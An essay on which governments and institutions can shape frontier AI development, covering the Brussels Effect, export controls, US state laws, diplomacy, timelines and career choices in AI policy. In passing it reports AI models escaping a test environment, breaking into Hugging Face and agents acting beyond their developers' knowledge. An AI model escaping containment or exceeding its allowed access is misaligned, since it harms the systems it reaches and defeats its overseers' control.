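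The EU's market size gives frontier developers a strong reason to operate there. The EU has about 450 million people and produces a little over a sixth of the world's economic output. None of the large American developers has left because of the AI Act, though one that develops a far more powerful model might care less about European customers.

*Regulatory capacity* is harder to judge. The Commission has the legal powers it needs, and companies have answered its requests. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

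The EU's *willingness to regulate* has weakened in places. It kept the rules for general-purpose models but postponed those for high-risk uses, such as medical devices and managing workers, until December 2027 or later. It also faces pressure from Trump, who accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. A Brussels Effect also requires the EU's rules to be stricter than everyone else's on at least some points, because otherwise companies would behave the same way without them. The EU's powers to inspect and withdraw models go well beyond those of American states, but Illinois may turn out to have the stricter rule on outside audits.

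European consumers are *inelastic targets* because they stay in Europe wherever a company puts its servers. OpenAI can't avoid the AI Act by moving a data centre to Texas if it still sells to people in Madrid. Training and internal testing are much easier to move, though. A European business that finds a compliant model too expensive or too limited could instead download a Chinese model with open weights. The act covers that model too if the developer offers it in the EU, but a recall would not remove copies already downloaded.

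*Non-divisibility* depends on what a rule covers. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers would train a separate one for Europe, so rules about training data or the assessment of the whole model should affect everyone who uses it. Companies can change features, labels and filters country by country, so rules about these need not affect users elsewhere. An American order about foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 because Anthropic could not separate users by nationality. If the order had instead covered users in particular countries, Anthropic could probably have blocked those countries and kept the model running elsewhere.

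### What companies have done so far

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is the most detailed early forecast, written two years before the AI Act became law. It reworks Bradford's conditions to give more weight to customers' behaviour and to the cost of offering two versions of a product, which is high if a company has to change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two sets of software. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to follow some of the EU's rules worldwide, especially for high-risk products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional.

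High-risk products made up only an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market, and the first draft of the act had no special rules for what the authors called foundation models. They thought a de facto effect was still possible for these models, because developers might want products built on them to comply with EU law by default. They also noted that legislators might add rules for general-purpose models, which they later did. Alex Engler was less optimistic. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings the same year, he expected only a limited Brussels Effect.

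The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so nobody can test most of this forecast yet. For frontier models, the best evidence in its favour is that nearly all the large Western developers signed the Code of Practice and have to assess risks for models they sell worldwide. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before there was a code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and California now requires them. A developer that publishes one in 2026 may therefore be doing so because of EU law, Californian law, an earlier promise or its own policy, and it is hard to tell which.

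Companies have also treated Europe separately. In 2024, Meta kept its new models that handle both text and images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The chatbot it launched in Europe in March 2025 could at first handle only text. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until April 2025 because of an EU competition law. These decisions had more to do with data protection and competition than with the AI Act, but they show that a company can respond to a European rule by releasing a reduced version there or by waiting. The rule then protects Europeans without changing the product for anyone else.

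Mok gives further reasons to expect a weaker effect than data protection law had. Many governments now want AI models trained in their own languages and under their own control, and the United States and China are competing through subsidies and export controls. The EU's influence depends on foreign companies wanting access to its single market, so it has less power over rivals who have other reasons to build AI. The EU can clearly make frontier developers answer questions and document their work, but there is not yet good evidence that it has changed how they train models.

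Other places use market access too. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to foreign systems that affect the Korean market and requires major foreign developers to appoint a local agent. Haggard and McKinney conclude that the law applies in practice to every frontier developer, because all of them have Korean users. But the highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a large developer, so the Korean government would have to rely on the companies' wish to keep good relations with it.

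China's market affects AI development abroad less than its size suggests. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a weak de facto Beijing Effect because companies often already make separate products for China. The leading American AI companies do not sell their models there. Siegmann and Anderljung thought Chinese standards were more likely to spread through exports, and this route has become more important as foreign developers build on Chinese open-weight models.

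### Laws that other governments copy

Legislators often start from a law that already exists, so a rule can spread even if no company chooses to follow it abroad. When the law is European, this is called the de jure Brussels Effect. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways it can happen. A foreign government may think the EU's law is good and suits its own aims, or the EU may promote the law in international bodies. Companies that already comply may want their own governments to adopt the same rules so that their local competitors face the same burden. The EU can also offer a government something in return for adopting the law, for instance in a trade agreement.

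The forecast was that countries with close trade links to the EU would copy parts of the AI Act, and that China was more likely to do so than the United States. The results so far are mixed. South Korea passed a comprehensive law with special duties for high-impact AI, which resembles the European approach, though Haggard and McKinney note that some of its detailed rules match California's. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 sets national goals and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, but puts no obligations on developers. Similar laws are weak evidence of copying, because two governments with the same problem may arrive at similar rules independently.

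The clearest recent example of AI rules spreading between jurisdictions is within the United States. New York's governor presented the RAISE Act as building on California's framework when she signed it, and Illinois then passed a similar law. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested that Californian rules might spread this way, but thought the US was unlikely to pass stricter AI legislation than the EU. They did not anticipate the use of export controls, which had a larger immediate effect on users worldwide than anything the EU has done.

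This route fails if a government copies the text of a law without the staff or political support to enforce it. It also takes years, so AI may have changed enough to make a rule obsolete by the time other countries copy it. Mistakes spread the same way good rules do, so Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a stronger Brussels Effect makes it more important for the EU to get its own law right.

### Policies that others learn from

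A government can also influence other governments by trying a policy and letting them see the result. They may then adopt the policy, change it or decide against it. This influence depends on somebody measuring how the policy worked, publishing the findings and getting them to officials who are still undecided.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Haggard and McKinney describe it as the leader in the science of model evaluation. Its influence does not depend on a British law, because other governments can use its methods without copying British policy. Japan's institute also evaluates frontier models, South Korea has set up its own institute, and both belong to an international network of such institutes. They could add evaluations in Japanese and Korean, which Britain and the United States have mostly left out. Researchers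 developed nearly all of today's evaluation methods in English, and a model may behave differently in those languages.

Other governments could learn from Illinois's audits whether outside auditors find problems that developers have missed. The EU's requests for information could show whether written questions produce useful answers about AI agents. Governments can also learn from the EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules when the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

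Foreign officials can't learn much from the American framework while its criteria are secret, even if it works well. De Mooy accepts that governments need to keep some test methods classified, but argues that they can publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as the United States has done for encryption and computer hardware. A government may also draw the wrong lesson from a single case. Britain's institute, for example, depends on developers' cooperation, and a smaller country that copied it might not get the same access to their models.

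### Negotiations between governments

A government can propose a treaty, join one, host talks or carry messages between rivals. These actions affect AI development indirectly, because other governments have to join the agreement and then enforce it at home. But an agreement is the only way to get common rules for American and Chinese developers, unless both governments independently choose the same rules.

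Countries without frontier developers have made some progress through diplomacy. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. That year, Japan led the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in writing a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. South Korea co-hosted the summit where companies made promises about safety frameworks. None of these agreements is binding. Smaller neutral countries such as Switzerland might serve as mediators, although a mediator can do little unless both sides want an agreement.

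The EU is now seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, EU officials hope that Trump's losses in the November midterm elections will make agreement easier. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. The EU has a good argument for cooperation, since agents that escape can attack computers in any country. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter from European organisations and researchers asks the EU to support it.

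China's July 2025 action plan for global AI governance supports a leading role for the United Nations and proposes that the UN's telecommunications agency take the lead on AI standards. Mok sees the plan partly as an attempt to gain influence over the rules, and contrasts it with an American plan that treated diplomacy mainly as a way to export American AI. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States can turn off other countries' access to AI overnight, both their economies and the American companies will suffer. Governments that depend on American models have reason to want common rules, but also to avoid offending the United States, which can cut off their access.

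### Measures of relevance

Any single measure of a jurisdiction's relevance captures only part of how it can affect AI development. The most common is the number of frontier developers, which puts the United States far ahead. This number is a good measure of authority over domestic developers, but it doesn't account for influence through market access. It also doesn't show whether the national government or a state has the more useful powers.

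The *share of computing power* shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States hosted about three quarters of the performance of the AI clusters in its data, and China hosted 15 per cent. The data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and companies have built much more since. The measure also counts computers by location, so it doesn't account for companies renting computers abroad or governments controlling the supply of chips.

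A country's *position in the supply chain* can make it more important than the other figures suggest. South Korea has few frontier developers but makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Its influence depends on how long buyers would need to find another supplier and whether the government would really accept the consequences of cutting them off, and we can't infer either from a high share of production.

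A jurisdiction can have a large market share because it contains many of developers' customers, as the EU does, or because its companies supply many of the models that people use. By the second measure, China looks much stronger than it does in a count of frontier developers. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among many models. About 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on Alibaba's Qwen family. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to choose cheap models, and its figures leave out the many people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly.

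*Binding powers* are the easiest to look up, but they may also be the easiest to misread. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion, while New York's maximum for a first violation would be $1 million. Yet a list of powers shows only part of a state's ability to act, as the American government delayed GPT-5.6 without any published legal power to do so. CERRE combines a state's ability and willingness to act into one measure of control because it considers either useless without the other.

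The table shows what each jurisdiction can do by each route at the end of 2026. Adding up the columns wouldn't show which jurisdictions matter most, because one with a single strong route may matter more than one with several weak ones.

| Jurisdiction | Developers at home | Chips and data centres | Market access | Laws others copy | Policies others learn from | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
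| **United States (federal)** | Most frontier developers; took two models offline in June | Chip export controls; most known AI computing power | Large market, few published conditions | Little, while its framework is secret | Little, for the same reason | Essential to any global deal; limited interest so far |
| **US states** | Most head offices are in California | Can influence data centre building | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | California's law spread to other states | Illinois's audits from 2028 | No seat of their own |
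| **European Union** | Few, including Mistral | ASML, mainly through the Dutch government | Can fine companies and withdraw models | Strong in data protection, uncertain in AI | First formal requests to frontier developers | Seeking a global pact |
| **China** | Close control; best models months behind | Large computing base, held back by chip controls | Large but separate market | Few countries share its political system | Extensive rules on AI-generated content | Essential to any global deal; favours the UN |
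| **United Kingdom** | Google DeepMind's head office | Limited | Smaller market | Limited | AI Security Institute's evaluations | Hosted the first AI Safety Summit |
| **South Korea** | Companies building national models | Most high-bandwidth memory | Law covers foreign developers; low fines | Possible model for a comprehensive law | Early experience with such a law | Co-hosted the 2024 summit |
| **Japan** | Few at the frontier | Silicon wafers and inspection equipment | Guidance without obligations on developers | Possible model for a lighter law | Evaluations and government guidance | Led the G7's voluntary code |

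## How timing and AI scenarios change the answer

A jurisdiction's relevance depends on how and when AI develops. The EU's power over foreign developers comes mainly from the sales they would lose by leaving its market, so the EU would have little power over a government that built AI for its armed forces and sold none of it. And if legislators need five years to make a law enforceable, a new law can't affect what developers do next year.

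### Gradual progress or a race

In *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* (January 2022), MathiasKB asked whether the five conditions for a Brussels Effect would hold in two imagined futures. In the slow one, private companies lead, each model is a little better than the last, and all five conditions hold. The EU wants to regulate, and its institutions are best at running a single market. That market is too big for companies to give up, and EU residents won't leave the Union to get unregulated AI. Companies would also rather build one compliant product than two. Microsoft, for example, applied EU privacy rules to its services worldwide.

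In the fast future, governments and a few companies race for a prize that goes mostly to the winner, and development looks more like the Manhattan Project than a series of product launches. MathiasKB thought that the EU would still want to regulate and that companies would still prefer a single version, but that the other three conditions would fail:

- **Market size:** the winner would gain so much that losing Europe's customers would be a price worth paying.
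- **Regulatory capacity:** member states would block rules that conflicted with their national interests, and the EU has no diplomatic tools strong enough to alter a race between other powers.
- **Inelastic targets:** a developer slowed down by EU law would move away, or lose to one that had.

The point about targets adds little to the market-size condition. The AI Act applies wherever a developer is based, so moving only helps a company that has already decided to do without European customers.

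In the comments, MaxRa doubted that companies would be so averse to regulation. MaxRa thought their managers and shareholders would worry more about losing control of AI as it improved, and might accept constraints on their development teams if these improved safety at a reasonable cost. MaxRa could even imagine companies accepting very high costs, as the nuclear industry perhaps has, and welcoming help from a competent outside regulator.

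### What has happened since

MathiasKB's two futures were slow progress led by companies and fast progress led by governments. Progress has instead been fast and led by companies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an idea of the speed. In a survey that opened on 20 April, the panel predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

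The market-size condition has held despite this so far. The large American developers still sell in Europe, and most of them signed the EU's code of practice. MaxRa's prediction has also been fairly accurate. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. But a company can want regulation in general without complying with a particular regulator. Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to file a report that the AI Act required about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test environment.

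Governments have meanwhile become much more involved. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, American officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to hold back its newest models, and used export controls when this failed. Europeans lost access to both models, although Anthropic had made no decision to leave the European market. MathiasKB had considered only developers who gave up Europe by choice. The EU's leverage now also depends on American officials letting the sale go ahead, and they may well intervene again. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said that the administration would probably use export controls against a company that did not "cooperate", according to Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*

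### If development becomes military or secret

Armed forces already use commercial models. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026), the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in July 2025. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies on classified systems. Anthropic was not among them, because it had asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. These arrangements are still far from a state project, because the companies build the models and also sell them to other customers.

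If the best models were built only for governments, the American defence and intelligence agencies would matter more, as would the congressional committees that fund and question them. So would their counterparts in Beijing. Countries that supply chips or chipmaking equipment would keep some influence, because a secret programme needs hardware as much as a commercial one. The EU would lose most of its relevance, because its treaties leave national security to the member states and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. US states would also matter less, since they can't regulate a federal weapons programme, though they might still affect where it gets its electricity.

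A company could also keep its best model to itself and use it for its own research. Much would then depend on what triggers a law's duties. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, finds a gap in the AI Act, whose duties apply once a company places a model on the market. California's law counts the computing power used in retraining, and Illinois's covers development as well as release, but the main disclosure duties in both states still depend on deployment.

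The European Commission takes a broader view of the act. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. But one of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market. The two statements are consistent only if the lifelong duties are limited to models that eventually reach the market, by release or otherwise. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is outside the act. If the official's reading prevails, the EU can act after a model escapes but has little power to intervene beforehand.

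### If capable open-weight models spread

No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the most relevant jurisdictions would be those with authority over whoever is about to publish the next one. At present this means China above all, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The United States can try to delay the next Chinese models by restricting developers' access to chips. It tightened those restrictions on 16 November 2026, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

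The EU has some legal authority over open models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence does not exempt the developers of the most advanced models from the AI Act's safety duties, and that the Commission also sent its August requests to Chinese companies. But a developer that gives its model away has fewer European sales to lose than one that charges for access, so the threat of exclusion from the EU market is weaker. Laws such as California's and New York's, which are aimed at a few large American companies, would also cover a smaller share of the danger. Every government would matter more to its own residents' safety, because it would have to protect hospitals and power grids from people using unsupervised models.

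### If companies and governments agree on limits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, a team inside each company to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. It creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

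The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, the US treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump said on the same trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Both governments seem willing to discuss limits, but neither has accepted one that the other could check.

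Which places would matter more under an agreement depends on its form. If it stays a promise by companies, the White House and the auditors matter most, along with any legislature that turns the promise into law, as Illinois has already done for audits. A treaty would involve China's foreign ministry and the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. It would also need people who could verify that both sides were complying. Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts know how to test models, and countries that make chips could help count the chips. The EU could use fines, which the accord lacks, to enforce agreed limits on anyone selling in Europe. US states would probably matter less, because Congress might override their laws to have a single national position.

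### How long each kind of measure takes

The table compares measures from their formal beginning, or from the event that prompted them, until they took effect.

| Measure | Beginning | Adoption | Effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
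| **EU amendments to the act** | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 8 months |
| **California's SB 53** | Bill introduced, January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| **Executive Order 14409** | Anthropic announces Mythos, April 2026 | 2 June 2026 | Framework reportedly finished in early August 2026 | 4 months |

California's twelve months understate how long the law took. The same senator had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September, so the whole effort took nearly two years. Most state bills never become law. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI-related bills across 46 state legislatures by July, while the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

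The EU's five years make it look slower than it is, for two reasons. The rules for general-purpose models were finalized only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so people in Brussels could still change a law that the Commission had proposed long before. Regulators can also move quickly once they have their powers. For example, the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it could enforce the rules. The Digital Omnibus amendments passed in eight months (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), but they were mostly meant to simplify and postpone existing requirements. They moved the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028, more than seven years after the original proposal.

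Executive orders are quick partly because they do less and are easy to undo. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order signed in June, expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Trump had pulled an earlier version over worries about competitiveness. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, he revoked President Biden's AI order, which was about 15 months old. Someone who wants a rule to last ten years has good reason to work through a legislature, even though it is slower.

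Whether any of these measures would come in time depends on when AGI arrives, and forecasts of that differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when most of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100. If it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had a median of 2047.

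Others expect major changes much sooner. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Early in 2026, the group moved its main estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the estimate slightly earlier again. These forecasts are not very stable, as researchers from the same group had moved their dates later during 2025, which *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows.

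The three forecasts are about different milestones, so they can't be averaged, but each can be compared with the lead times. A new EU law that began today and took as long as the AI Act would be enforceable in early 2032. That is too late if Irving is right, but seven years before even the experts' early date of 2039. A state law begun now at California's pace would take effect around the end of 2027, in time for nearly all of these forecasts. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2029 could still sensibly work in Brussels on how the AI Office uses its existing powers, rather than on the next act.

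### Policy windows

Governments often ignore a problem for years and then act within weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this in the 1980s with three streams that develop mostly separately: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics (including the public mood and who holds office). A policy window opens when the streams meet, usually because of a crisis or an election. It closes when attention moves on or officials feel they have done something. People who already have a proposal can present it as the answer to whatever has just gone wrong.

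The time between an event and the policy response varies widely. 80,000 Hours notes that Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but did not restrict cigarette advertising until nine years after the surgeon general linked smoking to lung cancer. AI policy had at least two windows for change in 2026. Anthropic's announcement of a model with exceptional hacking abilities led to an executive order within two months, and the White House accord came less than three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

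Some people now argue that anyone who expects superintelligence soon should plan a whole career around such windows. In an ordinary policy career, a person does a little good each year for thirty years or more, so starting with six years of study makes sense. If AI could take over AI research within one to four years, a few windows might account for most of the good a person ever does, and nobody can say when they will open. It would then be better to prepare broadly, work near the places where windows open, stay free to move, and reconsider every few months, because officials might by then like an idea they had dismissed. On this view, beginners can still contribute, because many questions in AI policy are so new that a determined person can become a leading expert on one within a year.

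The evidence for that last claim is a number of people who rose quickly. Nobody has counted those who tried and failed, so these cases show that a fast rise is possible, not that it is likely. There is also a good case for slow preparation, since a policy window is of little use to someone with nothing to propose. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act quickly partly because the Justice Department had wanted many of the powers in it for years. California's legislators could draw on the bill that the governor had vetoed. People on both sides cite the COVID-19 pandemic. 80,000 Hours points out that it turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight, while those who favour agility note that some of the most influential people in March 2020 had no special preparation and were just well placed.

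Planning for the wrong timeline has drawbacks either way, but the mistake can be harder to undo if AGI comes sooner than expected. A 24-year-old who skips a doctorate to work for a legislator can still go back and study if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, though they may have fewer senior posts open to them for a while. If they start the doctorate and the main decisions are made in 2029, they will have missed the chance to take part. This makes a moderate bet on short timelines reasonable even for someone who thinks them unlikely, but it doesn't justify betting everything on them. Officials remember who told them that disaster was two years away, and they may ignore an adviser who was wrong about that when the main decisions do come. Someone who works at an emergency pace because they expect AGI soon may also burn out if it takes longer.

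For readers who expect the key decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours recommends a middle course of moving into AI work earlier and choosing a short master's degree, a fellowship or a job in Congress over a long degree. Building a range of contacts is a similar hedge, because influence can shift quickly. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that by mid-June, two of the main architects of the administration's AI policy were stepping back or preparing to leave, and the commerce secretary had become one of the people in charge. Someone who knew only those two architects would have had to build new contacts.

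### Choosing without knowing the future

Since nobody knows which scenario will happen, a good choice is a place that does well across the ones that seem likely, even if it is not the best in any of them. For example, a Dutch lawyer might be able to join either the AI Office in Brussels or the ministry in The Hague that licenses exports of chipmaking machines. If companies go on selling their best models in Europe, the AI Office is probably more relevant. If development becomes military, the AI Office loses most of its influence, while the ministry still controls equipment that every programme needs. The ministry could also help to verify an agreement between the United States and China. A lawyer who thinks companies are very likely to stay in the lead should lean towards Brussels, while one who is quite unsure has a reason to prefer The Hague.

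Someone choosing between jobs can ignore scenarios in which all the options are equally useless. If superintelligence arrives before the lawyer could finish a probation period, neither job helps, so that possibility shouldn't affect which one to take. Scenarios count only to the extent that the choice makes a difference in them, so a fairly unlikely one can sometimes determine which job is better.

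People who have moved to a city tend to find reasons why it is important, so it helps to write down in advance what would change one's mind. The case for working on EU governance would weaken if a leading developer withheld its best model from Europe for a year, whether by choice or on American orders, or if a court ruled that the AI Act does not cover models before release. It would strengthen if a developer changed how it trains its models everywhere because of an AI Office requirement. People working in US state capitals have reason to watch Congress, where a bipartisan draft in June would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). An open-weight model that matched the best closed ones would be a reason to care more about Beijing. A written agreement between the United States and China that included inspections would make places with inspection expertise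 much more valuable.

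## Shaping frontier AI or preparing a country for it

People who work on AI governance may want to make frontier models safer, or to help one country cope with whatever models arrive. The best place to work depends on which goal they have. Norway is a poor place to pursue the first, because it has almost no influence on how American and Chinese companies train their models. But for helping Norwegians cope with AI, their own government is the most relevant one, because it decides how public hospitals defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks and what help people get if they lose their work to AI.

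The formula for the value of work does not settle this choice, because each person has to decide which gains count towards R. Someone who counts only changes in frontier models should give Norway an R close to zero, while someone who also counts the safety of Norwegians should not. *Development-facing* policy aims to change how companies build frontier models. It includes market-entry rules that companies can meet only by changing how they train or test a model.

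### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, believes that AI safety advocates in middle powers have chosen the wrong goal. According to his January 2026 essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, these advocates think the worst risks come from AI development in the United States and China, so they try to use their own governments to influence those two countries. They have pushed for safety laws in Brussels and London, asked ministers to lobby Washington and Beijing, and sought support for treaties.

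Leicht argues that this has little effect on American or Chinese developers. The most serious attempt is the EU's AI Act, which he describes as unpopular, repeatedly delayed and based on what people assumed about AI in 2023. He praises the safety chapter of the Code of Practice as a way of applying the act, but expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to get the US government's help in avoiding it. He is even more pessimistic about international policy and suspects that most people with real power over AI have never heard of the campaign for "red lines" at the United Nations.

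Leicht also expects these attempts to work less well as AI becomes a bigger political issue. Foreign rules are easiest to establish when mid-level officials negotiate them quietly and companies adapt before anyone powerful objects. He thinks the EU's data protection law may have succeeded this way. But governments now treat AI as a strategic asset, and American politicians watch for foreign laws that bind their technology companies. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would want Europeans to regulate American AI.

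Leicht thinks the attempts also do damage. Safety advocates in the United States have to answer the charge that they want to import European rules. Organisations that openly describe treaties as a way to constrain the United States make those treaties harder to get. When advocates in other countries ask their government to use its limited influence over Washington to benefit the whole world, ministers trust them less on other questions.

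He wants the same people, and the money behind them, to go to four national problems instead:

- **Misuse.** Criminals may target rich middle powers early because their governments are less prepared. These governments can't regulate the models, so a well-informed one would have to pay for defences, and European rearmament provides an occasion.
- **Economic disempowerment.** If AI replaces workers, income moves to the companies that own the AI. The US government can tax and redistribute that income, but other governments may be unable to.
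- **Stability.** A country with a temporary technological advantage may attack a rival while the advantage lasts. A government that feels desperate enough may also try to halt AI by cutting off chip supplies.
- **National AI strategy.** Governments need people who take the possible effects of advanced AI seriously. Leicht thinks this work is worthwhile even if it makes a government less interested in safety regulation.

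### The evidence for each claim

Leicht's conclusion combines claims about relevance, tractability and harm, and a reader can accept one without the others.

On *relevance*, he claims that middle powers can't change how frontier developers work. When he wrote, the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so the act's history could show delay and unpopularity, but not what happens when a regulator confronts a developer. That part of the argument is a forecast based on how the Trump administration has treated foreign regulation of American companies.

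The EU's enforcement since August 2026 is relevant to this forecast but not yet enough to settle it. The Commission has questioned leading developers and is reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Some readers of Leicht might have expected less, but he predicted failure only where enforcement became a real burden, and answering questions takes little effort. A proper test would come if the Commission ordered a company to change or withdraw a model and the company appealed to Washington. The dispute over whether the act covers models in testing fits his view that its reach at the frontier is uncertain. He also doubted that the act adds much to California's transparency rules, and he will be right unless the Commission learns things that California's officials don't.

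Researchers also disagree about whether compliance would change the model itself. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) set out both positions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. According to Christoph, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to Europeans, though safety requirements for frontier models may be an exception. Iradukunda points out that the Code of Practice's safety measures apply to the model. If Christoph is right about most rules, Leicht has another reason to doubt the EU's influence on AI development.

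On *tractability*, Leicht has to show that extra effort achieves little when aimed at foreign developers and would achieve more at home. For the first claim, he relies mainly on a comparison with data protection, a single case from a different industry. For the second, he points to rearmament and to how few people understand both advanced AI and national strategy. He gives no example of a national defence programme that safety advocates brought about, so his alternative is also largely untested.

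Schwab and colleagues provide a partial check by reviewing the AI laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer by the study's definition. They found 382 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, only 22 per cent of them in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea impose duties that depend on a property of the model, such as the computing power used to train it. Most of the other provisions concern how people use AI, for example in banks, public agencies and online platforms. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have "already made the pivot" that Leicht recommends.

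That conclusion goes a little too far. A rule on how a bank may use AI is quite different from a power grid that can withstand an AI-assisted attack. The study also leaves out computing power, skills and industrial policy, which make up much of what Leicht means by national strategy. It does show that middle-power governments are more willing to regulate the use of AI than its development, which is some evidence that work on use is easier.

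The claim about *harm* has the weakest evidence because it rests on Leicht's own observation of politics. He reports that some organisations have moved towards work on national sovereignty and avoid public links with the rest of the safety movement, but he doesn't name them. He also says that people do not yet widely believe one damaging idea, that the movement wants to regulate American business behind the backs of American voters. Someone who accepts his claim about relevance but not this one should expect work in a middle power aimed at shaping AI development to be wasted rather than harmful, while someone who accepts only the claim about harm might do the same work more quietly.

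### How a middle power might still influence developers

A middle power has at least five ways to influence frontier AI. It can fund safety research, control exports that developers need, act through international bodies, talk directly to American and Chinese officials, and set conditions for its own market. Leicht's objections apply most strongly to market rules and export controls, because the US government is likely to see these as coercion. They hardly apply to research funding, because a government can pay for a public record of AI incidents, or for better methods of auditing models, without anyone's permission. Quiet diplomacy also fits Leicht's own account of when foreign influence works. Small EU members can also exert influence by voting on EU law.

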